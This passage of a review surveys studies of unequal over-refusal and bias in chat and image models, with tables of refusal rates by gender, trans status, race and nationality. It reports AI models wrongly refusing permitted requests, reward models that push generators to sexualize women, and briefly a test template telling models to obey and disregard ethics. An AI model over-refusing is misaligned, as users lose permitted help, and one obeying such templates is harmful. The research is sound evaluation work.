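Zhang and colleagues balanced the prompts across topics, but they do not describe balancing the groups mentioned within each topic. If the 44 topics were equal in size, the 1,300 training examples would include about 60 on the two topics most directly about sexual content (adult advice and explicit content). An even split among women, men, transgender people and gay people would leave about 15 examples per group.

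This way of selecting prompts might still help the groups most affected by wrongful refusals. If the four test models refuse more harmless prompts about transgender women, more of those prompts will pass the selection and enter the training set with helpful answers. But if the models that judge harmlessness misclassify the same prompts as unsafe, the selection will discard the examples that could have corrected the error.

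Refusals also depend heavily on how a developer trained the model. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, Llama-3.2 1B complied with 78% of the harmless prompts and the larger Llama-3.1 405B with only 56%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 67% of the prompts that GPT-4.5 refused. These models are old, but the results suggest that over-refusal depends on more than a prompt's wording, so developers can reduce it.

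### Whether preference tuning keeps or amplifies bias

After fine-tuning on example answers, many developers train the model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. Ovalle and colleagues studied direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred answers more likely without a separate grader. They compared four versions of each of four language models: the original, one fine-tuned on example answers, one trained with DPO alone, and one trained with both.

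Researchers gave the models 90,000 openings such as "Alex came out as genderfluid and" and had a classifier judge whether each continuation portrayed the person negatively. The table shows how many percentage points more often this happened for transgender and nonbinary identities than for binary ones.

| Model | Original | Fine-tuned | DPO alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 14.7 | 14.6 | 10.9 | 14.7 |
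| Pythia 6.9B | 11.3 | 12.5 | 8.0 | 15.5 |
| Llama 7B | 7.0 | 10.2 | 6.8 | 13.6 |
| Llama 13B | 3.9 | 12.3 | 9.5 | 13.1 |

With both kinds of training, the gap grew in three of the four models, even though the training data was meant to make them helpful and harmless. DPO alone clearly reduced it in the two Pythia models. The paper reports three significant reductions, but the change for Llama 7B is far smaller than its margin of error, and the gap for Llama 13B more than doubled.

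The researchers suspect that the fine-tuning stage is responsible, though they didn't test this separately. DPO compares preferred answers with rejected ones, while fine-tuning uses only the preferred answers. When a dataset includes offensive material to demonstrate a refusal, a model fine-tuned on it never sees what it was supposed to avoid and may pick up the offensive content instead.

Ovalle and colleagues also measured what DPO had taught the models to favor. They took stigmatizing sentences, such as one calling a group unfit for professional work, and made versions about transgender or nonbinary people and versions about binary groups. For each version they calculated

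reward = log (probability after DPO ÷ probability before DPO)

A positive reward means DPO made the sentence more likely. A model with no preference would give the higher reward to the transgender or nonbinary version in half of the 15,600 pairs. One model did so in 51% of pairs, which could be chance, and the other seven did so in 58% to 92%.

Part of this preference might have come from the models' earlier training, but the link was weak. The correlation between a model's bias before DPO and its choices afterward ranged from 0.08 to 0.21 for the Llama models and was near zero or negative for the Pythia models. Starting from a less biased model may therefore not be enough.

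Neither test measured refusals, which the researchers list as a subject for future work. A model can write gloomy stories about transgender people and still answer every harmless question about them. Depending on the model, 4% to 27% of the sampled continuations that became much more negative after DPO involved sexual contexts. If a model adds sexual material to neutral prompts about transgender people, even an accurate output filter would block more of its responses.

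The models are small and several years old, and DPO differs from reinforcement learning with a grader. The study is good evidence that training for harmlessness doesn't necessarily remove a bias against transgender people, but we can't infer from it how large that bias is in current models.

### Grading the answer instead of the request

In the reinforcement learning stage for GPT-5, OpenAI stopped rewarding the model according to whether it had correctly refused. Yuan and colleagues call the new method safe completions. One grader scores how well an answer complies with the policy, from 0 to 1. Another scores how helpful it is, also from 0 to 1, and gives credit for a useful alternative or a well-explained refusal. The reward is

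reward = helpfulness × safety

A seriously unsafe answer gets zero however helpful it is, and a safe but useless one gets very little.

Refusal training made o3 sensitive to wording. In one example, it answered a technical question about igniting fireworks from a distance but refused to give the same information when the request began with "Tell me how to". If wording alone can change the response that much, an identity word might too. A grader that assesses the answer's content should be less sensitive to such cues, but OpenAI's graders are given the prompt as well as the answer, so the cues could still affect their grades.

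These invented scores show the effect a biased safety grader could have. A user asks for a non-explicit love scene between two women, which the policy allows. The full scene scores 0.9 for helpfulness, a toned-down version 0.7, and a polite refusal 0.3. The grader always gives the refusal a safety score of 1.

| Safety grader | Reward, full scene | Reward, toned-down scene | Reward, refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
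| Unbiased (safety 1 for both scenes) | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Mildly biased (0.6 and 0.9) | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.30 |
| Strongly biased (0.2 and 0.4) | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.30 |

Training favors the full scene if the grader is unbiased, a toned-down version if it is mildly biased, and a refusal only if it is strongly biased. If the grader is biased only against scenes with two women, the model will write fuller scenes for a woman and a man, and a tester would find the difference only by comparing the content of the answers.

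To isolate the effect of safe completions, OpenAI trained two otherwise identical models, one with that method and one with refusal training. It tested them on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, 9.4% of which were in the "Erotic" category. Across all categories, the safe-completion model was roughly as safe as the refusal-trained model on harmless prompts and slightly more helpful. Helpfulness improved most on malicious prompts, by more than one point on a four-point scale, because the model offered alternatives instead of only refusing. GPT-5 was also safer than o3 in every category, including "Erotic", but the two models differ in many other ways.

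These results provide little evidence about unequal errors. Yuan and colleagues don't break the results down by the group a prompt mentions. Their human evaluation, in which reviewers preferred the answers from safe completions, covered only illicit behavior. They also averaged helpfulness only over answers that an automated grader had judged safe. If that grader wrongly judged harmless scenes between women unsafe, the average would exclude them.

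According to Yuan and colleagues, Anthropic reported a related approach for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in which training favored answers that were both more helpful and within policy. Other methods change only how a model refuses. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a way to make refusals more constructive without changing which requests the model refuses. If a model wrongly refuses one group's requests more often, such a method will make those refusals more useful without reducing how often they happen.

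### Graders that reward sexualized pictures of women

Image generators have graders too, usually called reward models, which score a picture's quality or how well it fits the prompt. *Bias at the End of the Score* tested the effects of optimizing pictures for those scores. The generator turns random noise into a picture, and the researchers left it unchanged while adjusting the noise over 100 steps, each time in the direction that raised the score. Their prompts were harmless, such as a full-body photo of a woman or a man eating a pizza or riding a bike.

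The strongest effect came from PickScore, a reward model trained on which pictures anonymous users preferred. Optimizing for PickScore raised an NSFW detector's flag rate by 19 percentage points for pictures of women and 7 for pictures of men. The detector may be biased, but the researchers also measured the share of bare skin separately, and it increased 2.3 times as much for women as for men. Some pictures that began with a clothed woman ended with her in underwear or naked.

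Optimizing for other reward models changed the apparent race or gender of the people pictured. When the prompt named only an occupation, optimizing for ImageReward or HPS turned more than 80% of pictures of Black people into pictures that the researchers' software classified as showing white people. With ImageReward, 39% of pictures of women became pictures classified as showing men. These figures depend on software that guesses race and gender from appearance, but they suggest that who is pictured can strongly affect a score meant to measure quality.

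The study adjusted only the starting noise, using generators that produce a picture in one step. Developers also use reward models to fine-tune generators, and the effect of fine-tuning might be weaker or stronger.

The reward model PickScore favors sexualized pictures of women, whereas a biased filter flags harmless ones. A system that combines the two could block many harmless requests about women even if the filter made no mistakes, because the generator would turn a request for a woman eating pizza into a picture that breaks the rules. If the developer then used those blocks as labels for refusal training, the model would learn to refuse the harmless request. Since the filter isn't at fault in that case, the developer would have to correct the reward model or label each prompt by what the user asked for instead of by the generated picture.

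## Measured refusals of generative models, by group

A model can refuse requests about two groups at the same rate but make more errors on requests about one of them. Suppose a tester sends a model 100 allowed and 100 forbidden sexual requests about each group. For group A, the model refuses 20 of the allowed requests and 60 of the forbidden ones. For group B, it refuses none of the allowed requests and 80 of the forbidden ones. The model refuses 80 requests about each group, but group A fares worse on both types of error. The model wrongly refuses allowed requests only about group A, and it complies with 40 forbidden requests about group A, compared with 20 about group B.

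A test has to establish which requests the model should have refused before anyone can interpret a gap in refusal rates between groups. Few published tests do this well, and most cover models that developers have since replaced.

### What over-refusal benchmarks count

*OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of 4,600 harmless prompts for image generators in nine categories, including sexual content. The researchers had a language model turn questions from an older over-refusal dataset into image requests and discard any it judged harmful. People who checked a sample agreed with more than 92% of the model's "harmless" judgments in every category. To keep only prompts that might be refused, the researchers gave each one to another model, Chameleon-7B, eight times and dropped those it seldom refused. They also wrote harmful counterparts for a sample of the prompts.

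The table shows the share of sexual-category prompts that five systems refused.

| System | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Imagen 3 | 68.0% | 100% |
| FLUX1.1 Pro | 62.0% | 99.5% |
| DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT | 36.5% | 100% |
| DALL·E 3 through the API | 34.0% | 98.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 7.5% | 16.5% |

Across all categories, the systems that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones. But DALL·E 3 refused about as many harmful sexual prompts as Imagen 3 and only about half as many harmless ones, so strong protection doesn't require refusing 68% of harmless sexual prompts.

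These rates would be much lower in ordinary use, because the researchers kept only prompts that Chameleon-7B tended to refuse. They also counted any failure to return a picture as a refusal, including error messages and blacked-out images. Stable Diffusion 3.5 has no refusal training, so all of its refusals came from an external safety checker. FLUX relies on a similar check of the finished picture. For these two systems, the benchmark measures filters rather than learned refusals.

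Rewriting prompts can lower the refusal rate, but it can also change what the user asked for. When Cheng and colleagues had a language model rephrase the harmless sexual prompts, refusals by DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT fell from 36.5% to 7%. Only 66% of the rewritten prompts kept their original meaning.

The published *OVERT* tables don't separate prompts by the group they mention. Neither do the refusal scores in OpenAI's 2025 system card for GPT-4o image generation, where the chat model's refusals added an average of 8.5 percentage points to the rate of wrongful denials. If half of the permitted requests had been about women, that same average could have come from an increase of 8.5 points for all requests, or from an increase of 17 points for requests about women and none for the rest.

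### Harmless portraits that DALL·E 2 rejected

In *Stereotypes and Smut*, Ungless, Ross and Lauscher (2023) gave three image generators 231 prompts that combined everyday scenes with words for gender identities. One scene was a portrait of a smiling person petting a dog on a couch. DALL·E 2 rejected some prompts for this portrait that described the person as "trans", "transgender" or "cisgender", but accepted those that used only "man", "woman" or "person".

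The researchers suspect that their verb for petting, which can also have a sexual meaning, triggered the rejection when it appeared with one of the identity words. Some combinations got through, but the paper doesn't report how many failed, so we can't calculate a refusal rate or tell whether "transgender" was rejected more often than "cisgender".

The word "cisgender" also caused rejections, so the system seems to have reacted to explicit words about gender identity, not only to mentions of transgender people. The rejections still mainly affect transgender people, because users seldom specify that somebody is cisgender. According to the error message, the prompt might contain text that the "safety system" didn't allow, which suggests that a text filter blocked the prompt before the generator could respond.

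Stable Diffusion 1.5 made a different kind of error. Its safety checker blacked out some pictures after they were generated, most often for prompts with the word "transgender". Because it checked each picture separately, a single prompt could produce three pictures and one black square.

Some of those blocks may have been correct. Annotators labeled 984 pictures from the three generators and found nudity or implied nudity in 12% of those for trans identities, significantly more than for prompts that didn't mention trans status. The figure was 14% for "two-spirit", a term that some Indigenous North Americans use for their gender identity. If a generator sexualizes transgender people unprompted, even an accurate output filter will block more harmless requests about them. The user still doesn't get the picture, but the developer would have to fix the generator rather than the filter.

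### Sexual requests about women and men

Two studies of chat models compare women and men most directly. Balestri (2024), in *Examining Multimodal Gender and Content Bias in ChatGPT-4o*, asked ChatGPT in June 2024 for step-by-step instructions for sexual and violent acts, sending each request 30 times in separate sessions. Balestri (2025), in *Gender and content bias in Large Language Models*, repeated the test on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash in January 2025.

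Three of the requests about sexual acts and one about killing each had two versions, one about a man and one about a woman. The table shows how many of the 30 attempts produced an answer.

| Subject of the request | ChatGPT-4o, man | ChatGPT-4o, woman | Gemini 2.0 Flash, man | Gemini 2.0 Flash, woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nipples | 26 | 2 | 18 | 17 |
| Genitals | 10 | 6 | 28 | 7 |
| Intercourse | 7 | 0 | 8 | 2 |
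| All sexual requests (of 90) | 43 | 8 | 54 | 26 |
| Killing | 24 | 0 | 28 | 14 |

The best-known figures from these studies are averages over all four pairs. ChatGPT answered 56% of the requests about men and 7% of those about women, and Gemini answered 68% and 33%. These averages combine two opposite errors, refusing harmless requests and answering harmful ones. Answering a request about consensual sex is presumably harmless, so the higher refusal rate for women there means more over-refusal. Instructions for killing are never acceptable, so on that request the models protected women better than men.

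Excluding the killing requests, ChatGPT failed to answer 91% of the sexual requests about women and 52% of those about men. For Gemini, the figures were 71% and 40%. Balestri concludes that Gemini was less biased, and its gap was smaller, at 31 percentage points compared with ChatGPT's 39. But both models failed about 1.7 or 1.8 times as often on requests about women as on those about men, so the relative disparity was about the same.

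ChatGPT's gap came mostly from the two requests about nipples, which Gemini treated almost the same as each other. Gemini's gap came mostly from the two requests about genitals, where ChatGPT's counts of 10 and 6 could differ by chance. Coarser language about women doesn't explain Gemini's gap, since the request about male genitals used slang and the one about female genitals used the anatomical word.

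Each model answered only three pairs of sexual requests, many times each, so we know little about how the models respond to requests other than those six. The statistical tests in both papers treat every repetition as a separate observation, which makes the findings look more general than they are.

Each request was also wrapped in a template that told the model to obey, begin with an agreeable phrase and disregard ethics. A model could reasonably refuse such a prompt more often, so the absolute refusal rates are a poor guide to how it would treat somebody who simply asks for advice on sex. The template was the same for women and men, so it can't explain the gap by itself. Whether a refusal was an error depends on the company's policy, but at least one answer, Gemini's instructions for intercourse with a man, was clearly mild and consisted largely of advice about trust, boundaries and communication.

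Balestri also asked ChatGPT to add partly nude people to a generated picture. It didn't produce a bare-chested man or woman in ten attempts at each. Because it rejected every request, this test couldn't reveal a gap between men and women, and it doesn't show that ChatGPT would treat milder pictures of them equally.

### Sexualized requests about girls

For requests a model should refuse, a lower refusal rate means less protection. *Adultification Bias in LLMs and Text-to-Image Models* (Castleman and Korolova, 2025) tested whether AI models treat Black girls as older and more sexual than their white peers, a bias that earlier research had found in people. Part of the study measured how often Meta's image generator refused sexualized requests about Black, white and Asian girls. The experiments ran from November 2024 to April 2025.

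The researchers sent each request at least 15 times. The generator was less likely to refuse when the request specified a Black girl, and the gap was widest at the youngest age tested, but none of the differences was statistically significant. With only 15 attempts per group, the test could detect only very large gaps. Even 15 refusals for one group and 11 for another would not have been significant. The researchers kept the number low because Meta offered no official API for the generator and they risked losing access. The finding is too weak to establish that the gap exists, but it is a reason to run a larger test.

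The requests covered several ages, including young adults. The only acceptable refusal rate for requests about minors is 100% for every group. Closing the gap by refusing fewer requests about white and Asian girls would make the generator more dangerous.

Wording also made a large difference. When a request described girls of about the same age in different words, refusals fell by 91% for Black girls and by 74% for white girls. A generator that refuses a forbidden request only when it is worded one way won't reliably protect any group, and a test that uses a single wording could miss both this failure and the gap between groups.

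When the stated age was 14, annotators judged the Black girls in Meta's generated pictures to be about 1.2 years older than the white girls. An output filter that estimates age from appearance could therefore miss more forbidden pictures of Black girls, even if it applied the same standard to every face.

### Gaps that have nothing to do with sex

Identity can change a model's refusals even when a request isn't sexual. In *A Sociotechnical Lens for Evaluating Computer Vision Models* (2024), published in a journal in 2026 as *Refusal as Silence*, Luo, Kim and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4V to classify the gender and emotion of people in 630 images from YouTube and TikTok videos about vaccines and climate change. The prompts assigned different personas, such as a transgender woman, while the images stayed the same.

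GPT-4V refused more often with transgender and nonbinary personas. With a Black transgender persona, it refused for 39.68% of the pictures. If a company wants its model to avoid guessing strangers' gender, these refusals were correct and the answers given to other personas were mistakes. Either way, the rule should not depend on who seems to be asking. This gap follows the persona, whereas gaps in image filters follow the person pictured. A transgender woman who asks a model about her own photo could encounter both.

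*VISTA* (2026) reports how often six vision-language models refused to answer questions about people of different races. Four of them refused at most 2.2% of the time for any group. Qwen2-VL refused 50.8% of questions about Asian people and 35.4% about Black people, while Phi-3.5-Vision refused 64.7% about Asian people and 49.1% about Middle Eastern people. Only these two models had large gaps between groups. A model that almost never refuses can't have a large gap in over-refusal, though its answers may still differ greatly by group.

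Text models also differ in how often they refuse. In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) asked three small models how they would feel about social situations, such as renting a room to a person with a given nationality and mental health history. Llama 3.1 8B refused 43 of 60 times when the person was North Korean and 20 of 60 times when the person was American. When asked instead what action somebody should take, it refused 58 times for the North Korean and 33 times for the American. Gemma 3 and Mistral refused none of the requests.

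Nationality may not be the real cause, because Llama could have associated North Korea with sanctions. But Kashif and colleagues cite a similar pattern in a 2024 study by Khaoula Chehbouni and colleagues, which found that the older Llama 2 refused nontoxic prompts containing names associated with Muslims far more often than those containing names associated with white people.

These results show that unequal refusals don't require a biased sexual filter. General caution about sensitive groups could also produce them. If a model refuses more questions about lesbians' sexual health than about straight women's, a tester would need to ask matching questions about both groups on a neutral subject, such as dental care, to find out whether the sexual subject made a difference.

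### Why testers should repeat each request

Most generative models choose their output partly at random, so a model may refuse a request once and accept it the next time. In *Physiognomy Revisited*, Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh (2026) measured this with 1,002 AI-generated faces. They asked two image models to make each person look Asian, Black, Hispanic or white and either gay or straight, which came to 8,016 requests per model. They repeated each request five times under the same conditions. Most of the work took place between December 2025 and January 2026.

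After five tries, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image still refused only 5 of the 8,016 requests, and its decisions were consistent across tries. OpenAI's GPT Image 1 mini still refused 1,896 (24%), and it often refused a request on one try and fulfilled it on another.

When decisions vary like this, the size of a gap depends on how the tester counts refusals. In the invented example below, a model has an 80% chance of refusing a request about group A and a 60% chance of refusing one about group B, and each try is independent.

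| What the tester counts | Group A | Group B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal on a single try | 80% | 60% | 1.3 |
| Refusal on all five tries | 33% | 8% | 4.2 |
| Refusal on at least one of five tries | 99.97% | 99% | 1.0 |

The same behavior can appear as a large gap between groups, a small one or none, depending on the measure. The first row describes a user who asks once and gives up, and the second describes one who keeps trying. A tester who asks only once about each group may rank the groups in the wrong order, because there is a 12% chance that the model will accept the request about A and refuse the one about B.

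OpenAI's model refused requests to make a face look "gay" more often than "straight", and requests for Asian and Hispanic faces more often than for Black and white ones. None of the requests was sexual. The stated reason was usually to avoid stereotypes, which is a sensible concern when somebody asks for a face to "look gay", so it is hard to call the refusals errors. The concern also applies to "look straight", but perhaps less strongly, since stereotypes of gay people's appearance are more familiar. A better test of over-refusal would use requests in which being gay is incidental, such as a picture of a gay couple cooking dinner.

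OpenAI's model refused 17% to 30% of requests, depending on which of three face collections the pictures came from. A small change in the request could matter even more. When Datta and colleagues first asked for faces that looked as if the person had a criminal record, OpenAI's model refused 79% of the requests for Black faces. After they added instructions not to include text or make the picture look like a mugshot, it complied with more than 97% of all requests in the experiment.

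Repetition can't replace a varied set of requests. With 1,000 queries, a tester would learn more about a gap in refusal rates between groups by sending 200 pairs of requests, each version two or three times, than by repeating a few sentences 30 times, as Balestri did.

### Refusals that disappear from the count

Some studies of bias discard refusals before analyzing the responses. A researcher studying how a model portrays transgender people may have no use for a bare "I can't help with that". But if the model refuses more often for one group, discarding refusals removes the evidence of unequal treatment.

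Kashif and colleagues put the 154 refusals from their experiments back into the data and ran seven common bias-measuring tools on it. None detected that Llama refused North Korean prompts more often. For several tools, adding the refusals made the answers about North Koreans look less biased, because a polite refusal contains no insulting words. One word list showed a larger gap, but only because it included "can" as an offensive term and so matched "I can't".

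Testers often count refusals by searching for phrases such as "I can't", but this can miss refusals that use different punctuation. In the second experiment, Llama wrote 20 of its 91 refusals with a curly apostrophe, so a search using only a straight apostrophe would have found 71. All 20 were about North Koreans, so missing them would have lowered the ratio between the two groups from 1.76 to 1.15.

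Answers that begin with a disclaimer need their own category, because disclaimers and refusals affected different groups in the first experiment. Among the answers that weren't refusals, 28 of 160 about Americans opened with a reminder that the model was an AI, compared with 8 of 137 about North Koreans.

### Untested requests

The comparisons that involve sexual content all used models from April 2025 or earlier. No published test seems to compare current models' responses to matched questions about sexual health, or to matched requests for romantic scenes with same-sex and different-sex couples. Inherited filter errors would matter most to ordinary users on these requests, and the responses are easy to judge because most developers' policies clearly allow such requests.

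Such a test would have to be fairly large. If a model refused 5% of harmless requests about one group and 2% about another, a tester would need about 600 different requests per group for an 80% chance of detecting the gap. Using the same requests for both groups, changing only the identity, would usually reduce that number. The tester would also have to distinguish the model's own refusals from blocks by a filter, which most of the studies in the table didn't do.

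| Study | Model | Type of error | Direction of the gap | Was sexual content the trigger? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ungless and colleagues | DALL·E 2 | Over-refusal, probably by a filter | More for "trans", "transgender" and "cisgender" than for unmarked terms | Probably |
| Ungless and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Filter blocks, some perhaps correct | Most often for "transgender" | Yes |
| Balestri | ChatGPT-4o | Probably over-refusal | More for women | Yes |
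| Balestri | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Probably over-refusal | More for women | Yes |
| Balestri | ChatGPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash | Missed refusal | More for violence against men | No |
| Castleman and Korolova | Meta's image generator | Missed refusal | More for Black girls, but not statistically significant | Yes |
| Luo and colleagues | GPT-4V | Unclear | More refusals for transgender and nonbinary personas | No |
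| *VISTA* | Qwen2-VL and Phi-3.5-Vision | Unclear | Most refusals for Asian people | No |
| Kashif and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Unclear | More refusals for North Koreans than for Americans | No |
| Datta and colleagues | GPT Image 1 mini | Unclear | More refusals for "gay" than for "straight" | No |
| Cheng and colleagues | Five image generators | Over-refusal and missed refusal | Not measured | Yes, in one of nine categories |
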